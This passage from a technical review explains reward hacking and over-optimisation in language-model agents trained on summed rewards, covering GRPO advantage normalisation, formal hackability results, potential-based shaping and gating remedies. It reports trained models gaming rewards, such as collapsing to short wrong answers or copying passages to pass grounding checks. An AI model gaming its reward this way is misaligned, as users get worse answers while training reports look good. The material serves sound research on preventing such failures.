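# Reward hacking and over-optimisation in agents trained for accuracy, efficiency and faithfulness together

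## How an agent is trained on several rewards, and what reward hacking means

In machine learning, reward hacking is behaviour that raises a system's reward without serving the designer's purpose, and often while harming it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models and, increasingly, language-model agents, which write text and also call tools such as search engines. They usually want an agent to answer correctly, work efficiently and base its answers on evidence it has found. Each goal is scored separately, and the training software combines the scores into one number. That number can rise while the agent gets worse, because some of the scores are much easier to earn than others.

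### A search agent and its training loop

Accuracy, efficiency and faithfulness are all desirable in a search agent, a language model that looks things up before it answers. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Search-R1*, and Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat its design as typical in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*. The prompt instructs the model to reason first, inside a marked block, whenever it receives new information. If the model lacks some fact, it writes a search query between two markers. The software detects the closing marker, sends the query to a search engine and inserts the top results into the text. The model then either searches again or writes a final answer between another pair of markers. If it does neither, the software inserts a message that the action was not correct and that the model should rethink. The episode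 ends when the agent answers or reaches a fixed limit on actions.

Training needs only questions with known answers. The agent attempts a question, a reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy, the rule that picks actions, as the model itself. The reward is usually zero at every step except the last. Jin and colleagues leave retrieved text out of the update because the search engine supplied those words, and the model should not learn from them as if it had chosen them.

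Their reward is 1 if an attempt's final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for good formatting and no penalty for extra searches. Even so, across seven question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 41 per cent over methods that use retrieval without this training, and a 3-billion-parameter model by 20 per cent. One reward term was enough to teach a model to search, so the case for adding more terms has to rest on what that one misses.

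### Outcome reward, process reward and the three aims

A score for the final answer is an outcome reward. A score for an intermediate step, such as a search or a line of reasoning, is a process reward. Outcome rewards are often too sparse to learn from. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same question, and if every attempt fails, they all score zero and the comparison yields nothing. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, calculates how often attempts all score the same. If the agent solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts will all score the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the agent solves one time in twenty, a group of eight attempts is uninformative about 66 per cent of the time. Larger groups help, but the group size needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so hard questions require a lot of computation.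 Giving partial credit for completed subtasks requires less.

An outcome reward also does not measure how the agent got its answer. If one agent answers correctly from a passage it read, and another ignores the search results and happens to be right from memory, exact match gives both the same reward. *Search-G1* (2026) starts from the observation that two equally correct attempts may deserve different credit, depending on whether the question needed a search and whether the answer used what the search returned. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the same point about checkable rewards in general in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A unit test or an answer key is objective, but it checks only the end product, so it leaves room for guessing, invented reasoning and misuse of tools.

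Because of these gaps, designers add reward terms for the three aims. Each aim needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

The proxy for accuracy is agreement with a reference answer. Exact match gives zero to a right answer that is worded slightly differently. Token-level F1 gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that the agent produced.

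The proxies for efficiency are counts. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point to any response under 200 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of practical lessons from training runs, subtracts a penalty that depends on the number of tool calls. *GRASP* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search agent for the fraction of its allowed turns that it leaves unused.

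Faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's answer and reasoning depend on and agree with the evidence it retrieved or cites. It is harder to measure, and its proxies differ more. Verma measures the overlap between the words of the answer and the words of the retrieved passages. Gandhi and colleagues check whether the agent opened the paragraphs that the dataset marks as containing the supporting facts. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares, at each step, how likely the agent's action is with and without the retrieved evidence, and rewards actions that the evidence affected. An agent can satisfy one of these proxies and fail another, for example by opening the right paragraph and then ignoring it, or by copying a wrong name from a retrieved page.

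### The weighted sum and the advantage

The usual way to merge the terms is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the score on reward term i, wᵢ is the weight the designer gives it, and R is the combined reward, the only number the training algorithm receives. The primary term represents the task itself, usually correctness, and the others are auxiliary terms. For example, Gandhi and colleagues' reward is the sum of the answer's F1, 0.7 times a score for reading the right paragraphs, 0.15 for finding useful documents with both of the agent's search tools, and 0.15 times the efficiency score, which counts only when the answer's F1 exceeds 0.5. They leave the answer term at full weight and cap the auxiliary terms at 1.0 in total so that accuracy remains the main influence on training, and they describe this as a guard against reward hacking.

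That keeps a correct answer ahead, but only by a modest margin. An attempt that finds and reads all the right material but answers wrongly can still score 0.85, while one that answers correctly from memory, reading nothing, scores between 1.0 and 1.15. The combined reward also doesn't show how much each part contributes. Its average rose from about 0.26 to about 1.22 over training, which could mean an answer score of 0.9 with weak reading or an answer score of 0.4 with nearly perfect reading. Gandhi and colleagues could tell the difference because they also scored answers separately on held-out questions, where their agent did better than the search baselines.

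What the agent learns depends on how the training algorithm uses R. The most common algorithm in this literature is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. For each question it draws a group of responses, scores them all, and gives each one an advantage, a measure of how much better than its group it did:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

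Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage sets how strong the change is. The advantage is the algorithm's only measure of quality, so a mediocre response in a group of poor ones is strongly reinforced.

As an example, suppose a reward has two terms, correctness and brevity, each worth 0 or 1 and weighted 0.5, and a group contains four responses to one question.

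| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.41 |

The group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.35. (Some implementations divide by the number of responses minus one when they compute the standard deviation, which changes the normalised scores of the best and worst responses from ±1.41 to ±1.22 and changes nothing else.) The algorithm correctly favours the best response and penalises the worst. But it gives the two middle responses, a long correct answer and a short wrong one, the same score, although almost any user would prefer the correct one.

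Weighting correctness more heavily than brevity solves the problem in this group. With 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on brevity, the long correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.53 and the short wrong one about −0.53. But when all four answers to a hard question are wrong and two of them are short, the short ones get +1 and the long ones −1. Lowering the weight on brevity to 0.01 doesn't change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. On hard questions, even a tiny bonus for brevity can therefore push the model towards short wrong answers as strongly as a large one. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, keeps the advantages proportional to the weight.

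*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same loss of information in a different way. With two yes-or-no reward terms and two responses per question, total scores of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same advantages. So when the other response fails both terms, a response that satisfies both gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one.

Li and colleagues give an example using versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which they asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. The version trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. The version trained on correctness plus the bonus for staying under 200 tokens used 8 tokens and answered 1. Both replies earn one point under the summed reward, as in the middle rows of the table. Which reply training favours depends on which the model can produce more reliably,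 and Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training favours the reward term that is easier to earn.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic gets a higher proxy reward than one that cleans the other two rooms, but a lower true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

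Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, and so ranks no policy above another. By this standard, nearly every useful reward is hackable. A hackable reward is one where training could reach a bad policy, and experiments are needed to show whether a given run does. Researchers usually reserve "reward hacking" for runs that do.

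Over-optimisation, a closely related idea, means continuing to train on a proxy after further gains in it have begun to harm the real goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of a human judge and smaller models that imitated it. As they optimised for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and later fell. A length penalty could have a similar effect, first removing repetition without harming the answer and later removing reasoning that the answer needs.

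Both ideas are cases of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Skalse and colleagues trace the law to Goodhart's work in 1975. It covers more than one mechanism. In one, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so strong selection favours outputs with high noise as well as high quality, and the true reward lags behind the proxy. Gao and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about the noise, the true reward still keeps rising in this case. If the true reward starts to fall, there must be another explanation, such as optimisation reaching kinds of output for which the proxy was never accurate.

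### Flawed terms and sound terms badly combined

Some failures come from a single reward term that measures the wrong thing, and the remedy is a better measure. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded partly for collecting items along the course. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

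Reward hacking can also occur when each reward is measured correctly. Even with an accurate token count and a correct answer key, the sum of the length and accuracy rewards can favour short wrong answers. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in a model they trained on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had moved almost entirely to wrong answers with perfect format and length, which earn exactly 2. A more careful answer key would not have prevented this, because the problem was the rule that combined the scores. Yuan and colleagues add that the problem compounds, because once most attempts in a group are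 short and wrong, the algorithm has few correct ones to reinforce.

In real agents the two sources can be hard to separate. Verma trained a search agent on a sum of five terms: F1 for correctness, a reward for grounding the answer in retrieved passages, and penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed actions. By step 1,000 the training reward was about 0.50, but exact match on held-out questions had fallen to 19.9 per cent, from 26.8 per cent at step 500. Verma first suspected that a length limit was cutting answers off, but doubling the limit did not prevent the failure, so Verma blames the additive form of the reward. The case shows that a search agent's reward can look good while its answers get worse, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. It comes from one project, and the grounding term was open to abuse because it only compared the answer's words with those of the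 passages, so a wrong answer copied from a passage would pass. Verma's account of the agent's behaviour is also inconsistent, since it describes an agent that learned to search a lot, yet the log for step 1,000 records about one query.

### Proofs, experiments, company reports and detection tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on how common these failures are and what prevents them. The first is proofs, which establish what must happen under stated assumptions. Li and colleagues, for instance, analyse a policy with three possible actions and two yes-or-no rewards. Such a proof can show that adding rewards together is enough to cause a failure, without any accident of data or software, but it cannot show how closely a language model with billions of parameters fits the assumptions. The second is controlled experiments, which change one thing, such as a weight or a rule for combining terms, and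 hold the rest fixed. They can establish causes, mostly in small open models on mathematics and question answering, where a run takes little enough compute to repeat.

Companies that train agents at scale can report what happens with far larger models and harder tasks. Their reports are the best evidence that a failure occurs in practice, but weak evidence of how often, because the companies choose what to disclose and outsiders can rarely repeat the training. Detection tests measure how many known hacks a monitor or an audit catches and how many false alarms it raises. They don't cover hacks that nobody has yet thought to label.

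## What the proofs say about adding reward terms together

A combined reward is a proxy. The designer has some true reward in mind, such as correct answers with a mild preference for short ones, and trains the agent on a weighted sum that approximates it. General theorems about proxies therefore apply to it. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a more specific model of what GRPO does with a sum of two terms when one is easier to earn than the other.

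### Why almost every combined reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders by average total reward. In their example, a cleaning robot has eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean. If the robot must follow one of these with certainty, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable. It becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten gets 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the true reward.

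Language models draw each word at random from a distribution, so the relevant result for them is Skalse and colleagues' main theorem, which covers stochastic policies. The theorem requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, which means roughly that it includes every small variation on some policy. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically.

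A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions point in different directions, some change in these frequencies always raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that change. So if the true reward is correctness alone, adding a brevity term at any positive weight makes the true and combined rewards a hackable pair, as long as brevity can vary independently of correctness.

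The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best score on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. It does not hold for finite lists of policies. For any true reward, and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some non-constant proxy ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. Such a proxy has to be chosen carefully, though. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy values them equally. The two rewards are then unhackable for the deterministic robot. If the kitchen is worth 3, they become hackable, because the kitchen alone is now worth more than the other two rooms together (3 against 2.5), but the proxy still ranks two rooms above one.

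How much this matters for language models depends on the theorem's assumptions and its definition of hackability. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which a model with a length limit satisfies. But even billions of parameters cannot set the probability of every possible continuation independently, so the set of policies a network can represent may not contain an open set. For infinite sets without one, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and another that does not. Under the definition, a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and even if training would never reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict.

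Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

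### What happens to the qualities a reward omits

Rewards for agents usually cover only some of what users value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the effects of such omissions. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the proxy reward covers only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point an optimiser can raise one only by lowering another. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value.

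Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges to a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts.

A state with some attributes at their floors might still be acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Optimisation of any continuous, increasing but incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any level one cares to name, provided that two conditions hold:

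- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy and some path of optimisation that does not end in ruin. Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet it: as the optimiser puts more resources into an attribute, each further unit adds less utility, and eventually almost none. (The exact version also needs utility and resource use to be sums over the separate attributes, and the cost of raising any attribute to stay above some minimum.)

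Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the optimum raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1. The loss stops there because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not raise the proxy further.

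A search agent has a limited budget of tokens and searches. If the reward covers only correctness and brevity, explaining where the answer came from uses tokens without increasing the reward, so training should remove the explanation. But that loss is bounded, and the theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can keep getting worse. The theorem also assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, but in a search agent some valued behaviour helps to increase the reward. Jin and colleagues' agent learned to search although its reward covered only exact match, because searching led to right answers.

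Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is to keep revising the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that currently add most to utility for the resources they use. They prove that, with these revisions, each small stretch of optimisation increases utility, provided the optimiser wastes no resources. Designers of language-model agents more often add a reward term for each missing quality, so they need to know which terms they can add safely.

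### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified one safe kind of addition, which they called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

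where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount. Over an episode of T steps the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If the final potential is zero, every episode from the same starting point receives the same total, whatever the agent did. Every policy's average score therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best, even if Φ is a poor guide. The shaped reward and the original one rank all policies identically, so they are one of the rare unhackable pairs.

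Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show what can go wrong without the cancellation. An agent on a bicycle loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point on every round trip and can collect more than the goal is worth by going back and forth for long enough. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses 4 points and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus. Klassen also recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

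In episodes of finite length, the guarantee holds only if the potential of every final state is zero (Grzes, 2017, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*). Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the potential may change during training without breaking the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this result to keep improving its potential function as the agent learns.

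Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, potential-based terms are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, under an assumption about the environment's transitions called completeness. A term of another form may still be harmless in a particular task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies this to bonuses that a language model designed. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which course of action scores best. A bonus on every step is worse, because it can favour longer episodes.

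The theorem requires the potential to return to zero when the episode ends, which limits how much shaping can help agents trained with GRPO. If the potential is 0.2 for each supporting document found so far, an agent that finds two documents earns 0.4 in bonuses, then loses 0.4 at the final step. The bonus therefore has no effect if the algorithm scores each attempt by its total, and a potential of this kind can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to GRPO, using a model's score for the quality of the reasoning as the potential, and ends up with a bonus equal to the score of the finished response. The zero-potential condition rules out a bonus that remains at the end and differs between responses, so the cancellation argument alone does not show that this one is safe.

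Penalties for length and tool calls cannot take this form, because they are meant to change which response is best, by ranking a short correct answer above a long one. The theorem can justify terms that guide an agent towards a goal it already has, but a brevity term changes the goal, so the designer needs some other assurance that it will not make answers less correct.

### Two terms of unequal difficulty

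Li and colleagues study that case in a model small enough to analyse exactly. Training concerns a single prompt, two reward terms that are each 0 or 1, and three possible actions. Each action represents a whole way of responding:

- The null action earns neither term.
- The auxiliary action, such as a guess of a few words, always earns the auxiliary term, and earns the primary term with probability η (eta).
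- The primary action, such as working through the problem, earns both terms with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary term alone with probability ρ (rho) and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

Li and colleagues call η the compatibility of the two terms. When η is 0, no response can satisfy both, and when η is near 1, the same behaviour serves both. They call ρ the primary success rate, which is low when the task is hard.

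Their first theorem concerns symmetric rules for combining the terms, which give the same result if the two terms are swapped. The rule must also give more reward for one success than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. An equally weighted sum qualifies, but the minimum of the two terms does not, because it gives no reward for a single success. With a qualifying rule, the probability of the auxiliary action tends to 1 under the averaged GRPO update if η and ρ are both below 1 and each group has at least two responses. This holds for any step size and any starting policy that gives every action some chance, including one that strongly favours the primary action.

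The proof starts from the rewards. Both actions have the same chance η of earning both terms. When that doesn't happen, the auxiliary action still earns one term with certainty, while the primary action earns one only with probability ρ. The difference in average reward is therefore

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary action also has the higher average advantage, whatever the current policy. The null action has the lowest and gradually disappears. Once only the other two remain, their advantages must average to zero, so the auxiliary action's is positive and the primary action's is negative. From then on, each update moves probability from the primary action to the auxiliary one.

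Suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and both weights are 0.5. The prompt is easy, and the primary action answers it correctly 91 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the true reward is 0.9 times the primary term plus 0.1 times the auxiliary term.

| Action | Neither term | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Both | Combined reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
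| Auxiliary | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Primary | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The combined reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.55 for the auxiliary action and 0.5 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.505 for the primary action. The gap is only 0.045, but it always favours the auxiliary action, so the update does too, even though that action is correct one time in ten.

Li and colleagues calculated the whole course of training for groups of eight, starting from a policy that chose the null action 50 per cent of the time, the primary action 45 per cent and the auxiliary action 5 per cent. The primary action gains at first, because the model samples it often and it easily beats the null action. The auxiliary action then overtakes it and reaches a probability of 99 per cent after 10,235 updates. The true reward starts at about 0.38, rises, and then falls towards 0.19, which is the pattern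 of over-optimisation. The case also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition of reward hacking, with the starting policy as the reference. Weighted by how often that policy chose each action, the combined and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.93, so a designer who compared them before training would have found close agreement. Yet the trained policy does worse than the starting one.

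Whether this counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true reward weights the primary term by w_P and the auxiliary term by w_A, it is hacking when ρ × w_P exceeds w_A. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is a success rate of one in nine. On a prompt harder than that, a short wrong answer is the better choice by the designer's own standard, because a long attempt would rarely succeed. Li and colleagues' definition therefore distinguishes a policy that goes against the designer's preferences from one that follows them but gives an unwelcome result.

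The result also depends on the primary term being harder to earn. At ρ = 1 or η = 1, the two actions earn the same combined reward, and training favours whichever starts with the higher probability.

### Paying the auxiliary term only for correct answers

The remedy that Li and colleagues analyse is gating, which means paying the auxiliary term only when the response has earned the primary one. Their version is

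R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P and R_A are the two terms and λ is a positive number that sets how much the auxiliary term matters. With λ = 1, a response that earns only the primary term gets 0.5, one that earns both gets 1, and one that earns only the auxiliary term gets nothing.

In the worked case, the auxiliary action now earns 0.1 on average and the primary action still earns 0.505. Li and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the probability of the primary action tends to 1 for any positive λ, any η below 1, any ρ above 0 and any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof reverses the earlier one. A response that earns only the auxiliary term has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive, while the primary action's average advantage is higher than either alternative's.

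The theorem assumes that the designer has gated on the right term. Li and colleagues also propose an automatic method for choosing it, but the proof does not show that the method chooses correctly. Gating also does not help the agent find correct answers. If every response in a group is wrong, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. The primary action can also take a very long time to become dominant if η is close to 1 or ρ is small, because the two actions then earn nearly the same reward on average. In one case with ρ = 0.1, η = 0.95 and a start that favoured the auxiliary action, the model needed 1.2 million updates to raise the primary action's probability to 99 per cent.

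### Why a small weight does not protect

A simpler remedy is to give the auxiliary term a small weight. This succeeds in the worked case, where Li and colleagues calculate that the primary action wins once the primary term has about 1.1 times the weight of the auxiliary one. The remedy runs into problems on harder prompts, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

Suppose a group has four responses, all wrong, and only one is short. If brevity has weight w, the rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is w/4 and the standard deviation is w√3/4, so the short response's advantage is

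(w − w/4) / (w√3/4) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The weight w cancels, so the advantage is 1.73 whether w is 0.1 or 0.5. A correct answer would get the same advantage if it were the only response in the group to earn any reward. In general, if all n responses are wrong and K of them are short, each short one has an advantage of √((n − K)/K), which is larger when short responses are rarer. In a group of eight with one short response, the advantage is about 2.65.

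A single correct answer in the group changes this. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and the group contains one long correct answer, one short wrong answer and two long wrong ones. The correct answer gets about +1.72 and the short wrong one about −0.40. With equal weights, both would get +1. A small brevity weight therefore works in mixed groups but fails in groups where every answer is wrong, which become more common as prompts get harder.

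Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be for the primary action to win, with groups of eight and no overlap between the terms (η = 0). The table gives this limit as a fraction of the primary weight, for GRPO and for Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Each method is shown with two starting policies, one that chooses the primary action 85 per cent of the time and one that chooses the auxiliary action 60 per cent of the time.

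| Primary success rate ρ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, start favours primary | GRPO, start favours auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy prompts, GRPO has a wider range of safe auxiliary weights than Dr. GRPO. At ρ = 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe. On hard prompts, the safe range disappears. "None found" means that the auxiliary action won even with a weight one thousandth of the primary one, and at ρ = 0.2 or below it did so from both starting policies. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so a single weight has to be safe for the hardest of them, and under GRPO there may be no such weight. These figures come from numerical calculations within the model, not from theorems.

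The bottom row also shows that the training algorithm can make an agent learn the wrong behaviour even when the reward is perfect. Suppose the designer's true reward is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, and the agent trains on that reward. At ρ = 0.3 the primary action is worth 0.27 and the auxiliary action 0.1. When training starts from a policy that favours the auxiliary action, GRPO still ends on the auxiliary action, while Dr. GRPO ends on the primary one. The proxy and the true reward are identical, so the pair is unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, yet the agent trained with GRPO learns the worse behaviour. A proof that a reward is unhackable is useful to the designer only if the training algorithm maximises that reward.

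Normalising each term separately before adding them does not reliably solve the problem either. The first theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, a variant that does this, because MO-GRPO does not compute advantages from a single combined reward. In Li and colleagues' calculations for ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, with the same starting point as the worked case, MO-GRPO ends on the auxiliary action at η = 0.1 and on the primary action at η = 0.2.

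### How far the model's assumptions hold for agents

The proofs follow the average update, whereas real training draws a few responses at random and updates on those. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters with 300 simulated runs that sampled groups of responses. The auxiliary action won in every GRPO run, and in the median run it took 2,433 updates to reach a probability of 90 per cent, compared with 2,416 in the averaged calculation. The runs used a special case (ρ = 1, η = 0) in which both actions always earn one term and the auxiliary action starts ahead. They support the averaging, but don't test the harder claim that the auxiliary action overtakes a primary action that starts with a large lead.

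The theorems also describe only where training ends up, and getting there may take very many updates. With ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and a start that favours the primary action over the auxiliary one, the auxiliary action needs about a million updates to take over. A run that stops early might never show the problem. But Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy collapse within five training steps in a real model, so the theoretical update counts don't predict how quickly real failures happen.

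A fixed success rate is a more serious simplification. The model holds ρ constant, but training is meant to make the agent better at the task, which should raise ρ. Under a symmetric rule, a higher ρ narrows the gap between the two actions and slows the takeover, but it cannot reverse the outcome while ρ stays below 1. If the agent practises short guesses, it may instead lose skill at working problems through, which would lower ρ and widen the gap.

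The mathematical model also treats each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. In a language model, a habit of short answers learned on hard prompts could spread to easy ones, and skill learned on easy prompts could improve answers to hard ones. Li and colleagues found the predicted collapse in most of the language models they trained with symmetric rules. This suggests that the effects the mathematical model omits don't usually prevent the collapse, but the theorems don't establish this.

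The proofs cover only two yes-or-no terms, which leaves out many real rewards. Under token-level F1, for example, wrong answers can get different scores depending on how many words they share with the reference. Failures in a group then differ in accuracy score as well as length, and even a weak accuracy signal can outweigh a small brevity bonus. Adding terms can make matters worse because each one is another easy way to score, but Li and colleagues prove nothing about three or more.

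For agents, the largest gap in the proofs is that they treat a whole response as a single choice, rewarded once at the end. A search agent chooses repeatedly whether to search again, what to ask and when to stop, and each choice affects what it can do next. Process rewards can therefore accumulate, whereas in the proofs the auxiliary term is added at most once. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search earns 0.1, ten pointless searches followed by a wrong answer earn as much as a correct answer given at once.

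Rewarding individual steps can also weaken the mechanism that operates when every attempt in a group is wrong. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search for the information it adds, so the algorithm can still learn from such a group. If that reward reflects how useful the searches are, brevity is no longer the only difference between failed attempts, but if the agent can earn it with useless searches, it becomes one more term that is easy to earn. The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers episodes of many steps, but it protects only the policy that maximises the reward, and GRPO's normalisation can lead the agent to a different policy. Li and colleagues' theorems account for the normalisation but not for multiple steps.

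## Experiments on over-optimising learned reward models, singly and combined

Proofs show that training on a proxy can harm the real goal, but not at what point the harm begins in a real language model. Researchers first measured that point for learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use these models where no answer key exists, for instance to make a chatbot more helpful. A search agent gets the same kind of reward when a second model judges whether its answer is faithful to the sources.

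### A large model in place of the human judge

Collecting enough human ratings to follow the true score throughout training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score during training.

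Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the unchanged language model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning updates the model itself. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm older than GRPO that keeps each update small. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. It is the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

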